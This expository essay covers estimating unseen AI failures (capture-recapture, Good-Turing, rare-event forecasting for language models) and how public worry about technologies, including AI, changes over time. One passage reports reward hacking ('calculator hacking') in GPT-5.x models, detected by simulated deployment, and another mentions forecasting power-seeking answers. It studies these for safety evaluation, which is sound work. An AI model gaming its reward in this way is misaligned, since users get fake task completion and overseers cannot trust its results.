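Chao's formula is a form of capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by trapping them more than once. The simplest version compares two incomplete records. If one log contains 80 of an AI agent's actions, another contains 60, and 48 are in both, the second log recorded 60 percent of the actions in the first. If it also recorded 60 percent of all actions, there were 100 in total, of which 8 are in neither log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines the conditions for this kind of estimate, using synthetic data. The simple version fails if one outage stops both logs, because comparing them can't detect the actions both missed.

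Forecasting how many new kinds will appear in a much longer run is harder. If the further run has t times as many conversations as the sample, the Good-Toulmin estimate is the number of kinds seen once times t, minus the number seen twice times t², plus the number seen three times times t³, and so on. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that this works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond it. If no kind appeared more than twice in the example, another 10,000 conversations should reveal 12 − 6 = 6 new kinds, but another 100,000 should reveal 120 − 600 = −480, which is impossible. For a model that has ten million conversations a day, forecasting just the first day would require t = 1,000.

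If a failure has not appeared in n observations, the rule of three puts its probability below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. This is why the emergency braking system had to cover three times the acceptable distance without a needless stop. A harmful answer that never appeared in 10,000 test conversations could still occur in up to 0.03 percent of all conversations, or 3,000 times a day at 10 million conversations a day. The Good-Turing estimate is zero whenever every kind of failure in the sample appeared at least twice, but there may still be kinds that testers haven't found.

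### When the estimates go wrong

All these calculations assume that later use will resemble the testing. If the testers are software engineers and the users are teenagers, the 0.12 percent applies only to the engineers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely 12 models were to consume severe amounts of computing resources in response to a prompt. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. Fixing a bug can also expose others that were previously unreachable. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore treat their estimate as describing only one version of the software.

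The observations must also be independent. A tester who discovers a failure will usually try to reproduce it. If all the testers do this, no kind of failure appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero even if many kinds remain undiscovered. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a public bug archive causes the opposite error, because people file most bugs only once regardless of how many users encountered them. If every bug has one entry, the formula gives a missing mass of 100 percent. They recommend automatic crash reports, which count everyone affected.

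Testers also have to recognise new kinds of failure. The people who tried the GPT-4o update by hand did not identify its sycophancy, so conversations like theirs would have been counted as successes, and more of them would have made the model look safer. Testers must also sort the failures they do notice into kinds, and there is no single correct way to do this. If one tester records "wrong medical advice" five times and another records five different mistakes about five drugs, the second tester's records will give a higher estimate of the missing mass for the same conversations.

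None of these estimates measures severity. Misspelling a user's name and helping someone make a poison each count as one kind of failure seen once, so the 12,000 surprises a day could be trivial or disastrous. Testers can count severe failures separately, but they will usually have seen none, so they have to use the rule of three.

### Searching for a model's confident mistakes

In machine learning, an "unknown unknown" is usually an input that a model gets wrong with high confidence. This is closer to a mistaken known, with the model's confidence score in place of a person's belief. Early experiments used classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories, so their mistakes were much simpler than those of today's language models.

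For their 2011 workshop paper *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find errors in two classifiers that detected hate speech and adult content on web pages. Random checks are impractical for finding the pages such classifiers miss. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of pages of each type, inspectors would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it had missed, and would come across about 1,000 false alarms along the way.

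Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk were paid up to 50 cents for finding an error by the classifier, with more money the more confident the classifier had been. It took several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. With instant feedback, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find. Some also cheated by insisting that correct answers were wrong. The final version set separate tasks for finding harmless pages that the classifier had flagged and harmful pages that it had missed.

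For comparison, other people checked a random sample containing equal numbers of pages from each level of the classifier's confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among pages workers submitted | Errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with complete confidence. Another model could learn patterns in the errors, so they were not just isolated oddities. The percentages somewhat overstate how well the workers did, because the workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could drop their failed attempts. And since the workers were looking for errors, their success rate doesn't show how common errors are on the web.

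Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of where to look. In one experiment, they trained a classifier only on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It could learn to go by colour alone and confidently call a white dog a cat. Their search had two steps:

1. A program grouped the inputs that the classifier had confidently labelled, putting together those with similar features and similar confidence scores.
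2. It picked inputs from each group and asked a person for the correct label. It then returned more often to groups where it had found errors, while still sampling groups it knew little about.

They tested this on the pictures and on three collections of text. For one of these, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. The person could check only a fifth of the confident answers. When all the methods searched the same groups, theirs did best on three of the four collections and came a close second on the book reviews. On the pictures, it returned often to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and spent less time on white cats.

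The method relies on errors being clustered and on the data containing features that distinguish the clusters. The researchers ensured that there were clusters in three of the collections by removing whole groups of examples from the training data, but an engineer with an unfamiliar model can't be sure that its errors cluster. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) objects that this method rewards a search as much for finding the tenth copy of a mistake as for finding a new one. In one set of pictures, most of the first five errors that an ideal version of the strategy would find were tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead rewarded a search for covering different parts of the data, and it found a more varied set of errors.

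*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combined paid workers with an algorithm. The algorithm learned simple rules that approximated how a model made its confident predictions, and the workers received a rule to challenge. A rule such as "white animals are cats" gives people something specific to contradict, much as a guide word does in a HAZOP.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

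*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that language models now answer so many requests that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release. If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly produce none, but 500,000 requests have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one.

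*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to get more information from a small test. An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved. The study measured how likely each request was to make the model misbehave, even if it usually refused.

1. They chose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and generated many requests that might bring it out.
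2. For each request, they estimated the probability p of the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer.
3. They converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and kept the ten highest.
4. They plotted these scores against the logarithm of the number of requests one would expect to need before meeting one that bad. The points tended to lie close to a straight line.
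5. They extended the line to forecast the worst request in a much larger set.

When the method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Across all tests of the worst request, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It was also better than the simpler method at forecasting how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model may behave differently in an open conversation.

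These forecasts concern known unknowns, since someone has to name the behaviour before measuring it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, which is still far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

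Sampling a model until it gives a one-in-a-million answer takes a lot of computation, so other researchers make failures more common and then correct for the change. Suppose an altered model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and the original would give each of those answers one ten-thousandth as often. The original's rate is then about one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines classical methods for rare events with steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour, to estimate the chance of harmful answers in a given context. Without the correction, researchers would find failures but not estimate their probability, a distinction that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for the related task of producing likely examples of a rare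 behaviour, so that developers can see what it would look like.

OpenAI has tried to make pre-release tests resemble later use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model then measured how often each known kind occurred. After release, they compared these rates with the model's behaviour in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

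When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble. Its forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. But overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

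The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns reward in training without doing the task properly. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Tools such as web search are particularly difficult to reproduce in a simulation.

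Calculator hacking is also the best evidence in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that simulating a deployment can reveal unknown unknowns. The misbehaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release, though by then they already knew about the problem. The paper reports that OpenAI has since started using the method before releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set the threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of conversations. At ten million conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 300 times on the first day.

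## Why familiar technologies worry people less

Companies and governments rarely pay to search for hazards unless somebody is worried about what the search might find. Worry about a technology often fades once people have lived with it for some years, sometimes because they have learned that the hazard is small and sometimes even though they have learned nothing about it.

### Thirty technologies on nine scales

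Much of the research on this goes back to 1978, when the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues questioned 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, swimming and food colouring. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some judged how much each item benefited society, and others judged its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and rated the item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how new the risk was and how many people it might kill at once.

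The nine scales overlapped a good deal. If people thought that science understood a risk poorly, for example, they usually also thought that it was new. Factor analysis shows how few separate dimensions could account for most of the ratings:

1. Average everyone's ratings, which gives a table of 30 items by nine scales.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of scales is correlated.
3. Find the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among the items. This is the first factor.
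4. Find a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Stop when another factor would add little.
5. Calculate each scale's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and name the factor after the scales with the largest loadings.

The names of the two factors are a matter of judgment. Fischhoff's team called them "technological risk" and "severity", but psychologists now usually call them "unknown" and "dread". The unknown factor reflects how new, unobservable or poorly understood a hazard seems, and the dread factor how frightening and catastrophic it seems.

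Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. These are the loadings from both studies.

| A high rating means the risk is | Unknown, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Slow to cause harm | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Unclear to the people exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
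| Unclear to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Able to kill many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreadful | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the scale for dread loaded about equally on both factors, so the factors were less distinct than their modern names suggest. By 2013 it loaded clearly on the second factor, which accounted for 37 percent of the variation, up from 21 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison.

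In his review of this research, *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people's wish for strict regulation closely followed the dread factor and was much less related to how unknown a hazard seemed. Years of use make a technology less new and usually better understood, but they don't make its worst accident less deadly. Familiarity should therefore lower the unknown factor but may not reduce dread, so people could get used to a technology and still want the government to control it tightly.

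In 1978, nuclear power stood out on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest dread rating, and only handguns seemed riskier overall. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened between the two studies, so people had presumably learned something about how nuclear power fails. Dread can also fall, as it did for commercial aviation, which dropped on both factors over a period when accidents and deaths declined despite far more passengers.

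People also became more accepting of risk overall. In 1978, about half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, compared with 26 percent in 2013. But many of the risks had shrunk in the meantime. Smoking rates in the United States had nearly halved, and gun deaths per person had dropped by about a third from their 1975 peak. The original team also described its Oregon participants as liberal and environmentally minded. It is hard to say how much of the change is due to familiarity.

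A result from 2013 complicates the idea that familiarity reduces worry. With the other scales held constant, people judged newer technologies to be riskier, but they also gave higher risk ratings to technologies whose dangers were clear to the people exposed. As a technology becomes familiar, it gets older and its dangers usually become clearer, and these two changes seem to push perceived risk in opposite directions. The estimates are tentative because they cover nine overlapping scales and come from only 30 items. But smoking, a very familiar hazard, was among the riskiest items in both studies.

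### Six ways for worry to fade

Suppose a waste incinerator opens outside a town, and ten years later the residents worry about it less. At least six things could explain this.

| Mechanism | What happens in the town | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Years without an accident lower people's estimate of the danger. | Worry falls with each quiet year and jumps after an accident. |
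| Mere exposure | People come to like what they see every day. | Worry falls even among residents who have found out nothing about the plant. |
| Visible benefits | Jobs and cheap heating make the danger seem worthwhile. | Worry falls most among those who gain, and returns if the jobs go. |
| Habituation | The smell of smoke stops alarming people. | Worry falls while the measured danger stays the same or grows. |
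| Attention | People start worrying about the new motorway. | They stop mentioning the incinerator, but rate it as badly as ever when someone asks. |
| Generational turnover | Children grow up with the plant, and older residents die. | The average changes although no individual does. |

Most polls can't be used to distinguish between these, because they survey different people each time. A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can at least be used to separate turnover from the rest.

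People who live near nuclear plants tend to rate the risk lower than people further away, perhaps because they have learned from experience. Rogers (1997), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, suggests that neighbours weigh bad news against many ordinary days, while outsiders hear about the plant only when something goes wrong. He could not rule out that neighbours were reassured because their local economy depended on the plant. The most worried people may also have moved away, or never moved in.

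Years without an accident are good evidence that accidents aren't frequent, but they are very poor evidence about the risk of rare ones. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year would have a 97 percent chance of going thirty years without one. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99.7 percent. Neighbours can't tell these two plants apart from experience, although one is ten times as likely to have a major accident.

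Maria Luísa Lima surveyed people living near an incinerator eight times over five years, before and after it began operating, according to *Americans’ COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time* (Johnson, Mayorga and Kim, 2023). Perceived risk fell among those living closest. Lima called this habituation, though residents might also have been learning from five years without a disaster.

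According to Johnson and colleagues, Jocelyn Raude's team questioned people in French Guiana twice, three months apart, during an epidemic of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes. People's sense of their own risk of infection fell before the number of cases did, except among those who had started protecting themselves. People seem to have grown used to the risk, unless many of them thought they had already caught the disease and become immune.

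People do not automatically worry less about a hazard as it becomes familiar. Johnson and colleagues surveyed Americans about COVID-19 six times between February 2020 and April 2021. Perceived risk generally rose, even though COVID-19 probably became familiar faster than almost any other hazard. The number of cases was rising throughout, which suggests that people keep worrying if they can see the harm growing.

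The classic evidence for the mere exposure effect comes from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who reported in 1968 that people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar written characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. Those words and characters were harmless, so the finding only suggests that familiarity might also improve attitudes to technologies that can cause harm, such as incinerators.

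Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, provide some evidence for generational turnover as an explanation. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes, and asked them which were contributing to the decline of today's youth and which they had grown up with. About 73 percent blamed social media, 5 percent the radio and 2 percent novels. People were 56 percent more likely to blame something if they hadn't grown up with it.

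The 56 percent probably overstates the effect of personal experience. It corresponds to a gap of about 9 percentage points, which shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for some items being blamed more widely than others, regardless of who answered. The question also told participants that children appeared to be in decline, which encouraged them to look for something to blame. Still, the smaller gap suggests that some worry about a technology disappears as the people who remember life without it die.

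### Knowing a technology and knowing its hazards

People who use a technology every day may feel that they know it without knowing much about its hazards. Participants in the 2013 study, for example, rated antibiotics among the least risky of the 30 items. They thought that science understood the risks of antibiotics well, but that the people taking them understood those risks much less. Researchers distinguish subjective knowledge, which is what people think they know, from objective knowledge, which is what they would get right in a test. Johnson and colleagues note that the two can relate to perceived risk in different ways.

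Everyday use teaches people about hazards that appear quickly and have an obvious cause, such as hot pans, but almost nothing about harm that comes decades later or somewhere else. From the 1920s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that let customers see whether their shoes fitted. By the time American states began to ban the machines in the 1950s because of the radiation, a generation of customers had come to see them as ordinary. Similarly, people could use CFC spray cans for years without learning that the gas damaged the ozone layer.

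Learning turns a known unknown into a known known. With habituation, people stop asking the question even though it is still open. If they then take their own calm as evidence that the technology is safe, and it isn't, that belief is a mistaken known.

People can also become more worried about something familiar when they discover a hazard they hadn't been thinking about. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that school and college football had risen on both the dread and the unknown factors since 1978. They suggest that publicity about concussion taught people how much is still unknown about its long-term effects. Vaccinations also rose on both factors, though they had become safer and more effective.

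### IVF and nuclear power

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is probably the best-known case of a worry that faded. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that such techniques went against God's will. The bioethicist Leon Kass raised a more practical objection in the early 1970s, arguing that doctors could not ethically attempt IVF because they could not know beforehand whether it would harm the child.

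Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born apparently healthy in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, 60 percent of Americans favoured the procedure and 28 percent opposed it. By 2013, only 12 percent told the Pew Research Center that using IVF was morally wrong. The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but opposition clearly fell.

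Most of the change in opinion seems to have come before people could have got used to IVF, which counts against habituation and turnover as the main causes. Learning doesn't explain it well either, since one healthy baby shows only that IVF doesn't always cause obvious harm at birth. The benefit was front-page news, but good evidence about safety came later, from the millions of births that followed.

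That evidence included the hazard of multiple births, which had played little part in the early debate. Clinics often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy, and in 2000 about half of the American babies born through IVF and related treatments were twins, triplets or more. These babies are more likely to be born early and have health problems. Clinics have since reduced this risk by transferring fewer embryos.

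Familiarity with IVF has also done little to weaken the moral objection to destroying embryos. In 2024, Gallup found that 82 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent said the same of destroying frozen embryos left over from it. More healthy births would not settle that disagreement, because it was never about whether the procedure is safe.

Opinion on nuclear power has moved back and forth. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, 61 percent of Americans favoured it as a source of electricity in 2025, one point below the record set in 2010. The figure was 57 percent when Gallup first asked in 1994. Grist's *US support for nuclear power soars* reports that a majority opposed it for the first time in 2016. If support is a fair guide to worry, worry was lower in 2010 than in 1994, rose by 2016 and has since fallen.

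Familiarity alone can't explain this pattern, because it only grows over time. The Fukushima accident of 2011 doesn't seem to have caused the slump, since support a year later was still at least as high as in 2023, when it was 55 percent. Gallup points to oil prices. Americans have generally favored nuclear energy more when oil was expensive, and in early 2016 it was very cheap. Oil generates hardly any of the country's electricity, so presumably high fuel prices make people value any other source of energy more, which would make this an example of visible benefits increasing support.

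In another polling series, concern appears to have faded more steadily. Bisconti Research (2026) reports that support for nuclear energy grew from about half of Americans in 1983 to about three-quarters in 2026. The firm used an online panel in 2026 and argues that the public needs more communication about nuclear energy, so the level of support it reports isn't comparable with Gallup's. Both series show support near its peak in the mid-2020s.

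People are still less keen on a nuclear plant close to home. Gallup (2026) found that 53 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, down from 63 percent in 2001. Rogers's explanation covers both this opposition and the low worry among people who already live near a plant. A proposed plant has had no years of running without incident, and local people hear only the argument over whether to build it.

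### Nanotechnology and robots

In the 2000s, few people claimed to know much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, but those who did were much more likely to think that its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers therefore expected public support to grow as awareness spread, an idea known as the "familiarity hypothesis".

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Some participants read balanced information about the risks and benefits, and others did not. The information divided people by their values and didn't make them more favourable overall. People with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to be relaxed about industrial risks, became more favourable, while people with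 egalitarian and communal values became less so. The link between familiarity and support in earlier polls probably arose because people who already like new technology are more likely to read about it.

This is good evidence that information alone doesn't reassure people. It is much weaker evidence about whether living with a technology does, because reading a few paragraphs about nanotechnology is very different from using it for ten years without harm.

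Attitudes to robots fit the familiarity hypothesis less well, because they worsened as robots became more common. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed surveys of 80,396 people in 27 European Union countries from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The average attitude fell from 6.20 to 6.01 and then to 5.79 on a scale from 0 to 9. People still viewed robots favourably on the whole, but the decline was about as large as the shift psychologists usually produce when they try to change attitudes.

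The decline depended on what the robot was for. Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell from 5.00 to 4.17 between 2014 and 2017, while comfort with robot surgery and driverless cars rose slightly from a much lower level. Gnambs and Appel suspect that news about robots taking jobs was partly responsible for the drop in comfort at work. They also cite an older theory that people see the attractions of something while it is far off and its drawbacks as it gets closer.

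The European Commission, whose surveys these were, was more hopeful. European Scientist's *Europeans are becoming more sceptical of robots* quotes it as saying that people are more likely to trust technologies the more they use them or know about them. That may be true of individuals at any one time, but it could reflect the same self-selection as in the nanotechnology polls. Gnambs and Appel likewise expect attitudes to improve once people have hands-on experience of robots. In 2017, most Europeans had read a great deal about robots but had little experience of working with them.

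People may worry less about a technology once it has spread than while it is still spreading. *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) used surveys from 2000 to compare how much people in 25 countries thought various technologies and activities threatened the environment. Perceived risk was lower in countries where a technology was already common, and higher where it was growing fast. It was highest where the technology was still uncommon but had recently grown a lot, which is roughly where robots stood in Europe in the 2010s.

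Lima and colleagues compared different countries in a single year. Their results imply that worry rises as a technology arrives and falls once it is everywhere, but only if every country follows the same path. Countries where a technology is common may also be richer and regulate it better, so their citizens could have good reason to be calmer.

### The next device

Worry about technology's effect on children tends to shift to newer technologies. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Parents later worried about television, then video games, then smartphones, and few people now worry about radio drama.

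The psychologist Amy Orben described this in 2020 as a "Sisyphean cycle", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling a boulder uphill. A new device becomes popular with the young, parents and journalists grow alarmed, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists treat each device as unlike anything before it, so they start again almost from nothing, and good evidence takes years to gather. By the time they have some, children have taken up another device, and public attention and research money have moved to that one. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychology could become "an accomplice to a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

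People can stop worrying about a technology because their attention has moved elsewhere, without learning whether it was harmful. Socrates feared that writing would make students forgetful, and his is usually the first example when people list old panics to mock new ones, as they often do. *Citizens Versus the Internet* points out that he was not necessarily wrong, since human memory may well have changed since people passed on knowledge by word of mouth. People stopped worrying because they had come to depend on writing, which brought enormous benefits, even though no one had shown that memory was unharmed.

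Lists of old panics are also selective. They include novels and radio but not leaded petrol or asbestos, because the worries about those proved correct and governments acted on them. Anyone who judges a new worry by such a list will overestimate the chance that it is unfounded.

### The O-rings

Experts can get used to a hazard too, even while measuring it carefully. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, and the designers had not intended hot gas to damage either.

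After the second space shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the main rubber rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets. Tests indicated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still work, so they concluded that the joint was safe to fly. Damage appeared again in 1984. After a very cold launch in January 1985, they found that gas had blown past two of the main seals. Later that year they found that a main seal had failed completely and the backup behind it was damaged. Each time they found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying.

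In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals. She found that people had mostly followed the safety rules, carrying out the required analyses and presenting them at formal reviews, although she had expected to find managers knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. Each decision made sense in light of the one before, so damage that had surprised engineers in 1981 became something they expected and documented.

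The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected the reasoning that eroded seals were safe because earlier flights had survived the erosion. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint and could infer little about the next flight from the previous ones. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely, but by the rule of three, that record alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. Feynman heard failure estimates of about 1 in 100 from working engineers and 1 in 100,000 from managers.

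Not everyone had grown used to the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his superiors in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. Vaughan's account therefore describes NASA and Thiokol as organisations better than it describes everyone who worked there. For the organisations, the danger was partly an unknown known.

The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had yet flown. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The engineers had struggled to show that cold was the problem because they compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it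 found seal damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. The uneventful flights had helped make the joint seem safe, but the engineers needed the data from them to show the danger of cold.

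## Whether familiarity has reduced worry about AI

AI is a good test of whether worry fades as people get used to a technology. More than a billion people use it, only four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, which has the best repeated polls, worry rose sharply at the start and hasn't faded since, although some age groups have moved in opposite directions.

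### One question, six years

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of good tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the research. The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentages who were more concerned than excited. The last column, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), gives the percentage of adults who had used ChatGPT.

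| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 44 |

Pew used slightly different wording in 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. It also changed its ChatGPT question in 2026.

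Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, when fewer than one in five Americans had tried ChatGPT. Over the next three years, the share who had used it more than doubled, while concern stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Most of the increase therefore came before most people had used ChatGPT, and wider use hasn't reversed it.

Although overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The older group is the strongest example of fading worry in the series, but the share of its members who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7 to 8 percent. Most of the change must therefore have been towards being equally concerned and excited.

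The rise in worry among young people is harder to reconcile with the claim that worry fades with familiarity, because they use AI more. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Generational turnover should also have lowered worry among the young, since people tend to blame a technology less if they grew up with it, and a 20-year-old in 2026 was about 16 when ChatGPT came out.

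In another series, worry faded and then returned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In 2025, the decline could reasonably have been attributed to habituation. Lower familiarity does not explain the later rise, because the share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI grew from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026.

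Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The share answering "more good" fell by only 4 points, while the share giving no answer fell by 7. Much of the change may therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds.

### Polls that cannot be joined together

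Combining answers to different questions in one series can create a false trend. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did so in 2026. Quinnipiac offers only "more good" and "more harm". Comparing Gallup's 31 percent for "more harm" in 2025 with Quinnipiac's 55 percent in 2026 would show a rise of 24 points, although Gallup measured a rise of 8 points and Quinnipiac a rise of 11.

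Comparing polls that offer different answers can make opinion look steady. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent said much the same in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. But Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three definite answers. The two polls therefore can't show whether worry grew, shrank or stayed the same.

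Differently worded polls are still useful for measuring how common a worry is at one time. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. He also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure can't show whether the concern is growing, but YouGov repeated a question and found that more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race than in March 2025.

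### Users, individuals and countries

People who use AI can be less worried than people who don't, even while both groups become more worried. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of people use AI, and that 30 percent of users and 45 percent of non-users are worried, or 42 percent overall. A few years later, half of people use AI, and 45 percent of users and 60 percent of non-users are worried. The share of worried people is still 15 points lower among users, but it has risen to 52.5 percent overall.

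People who use AI worry less about it than people who don't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month.

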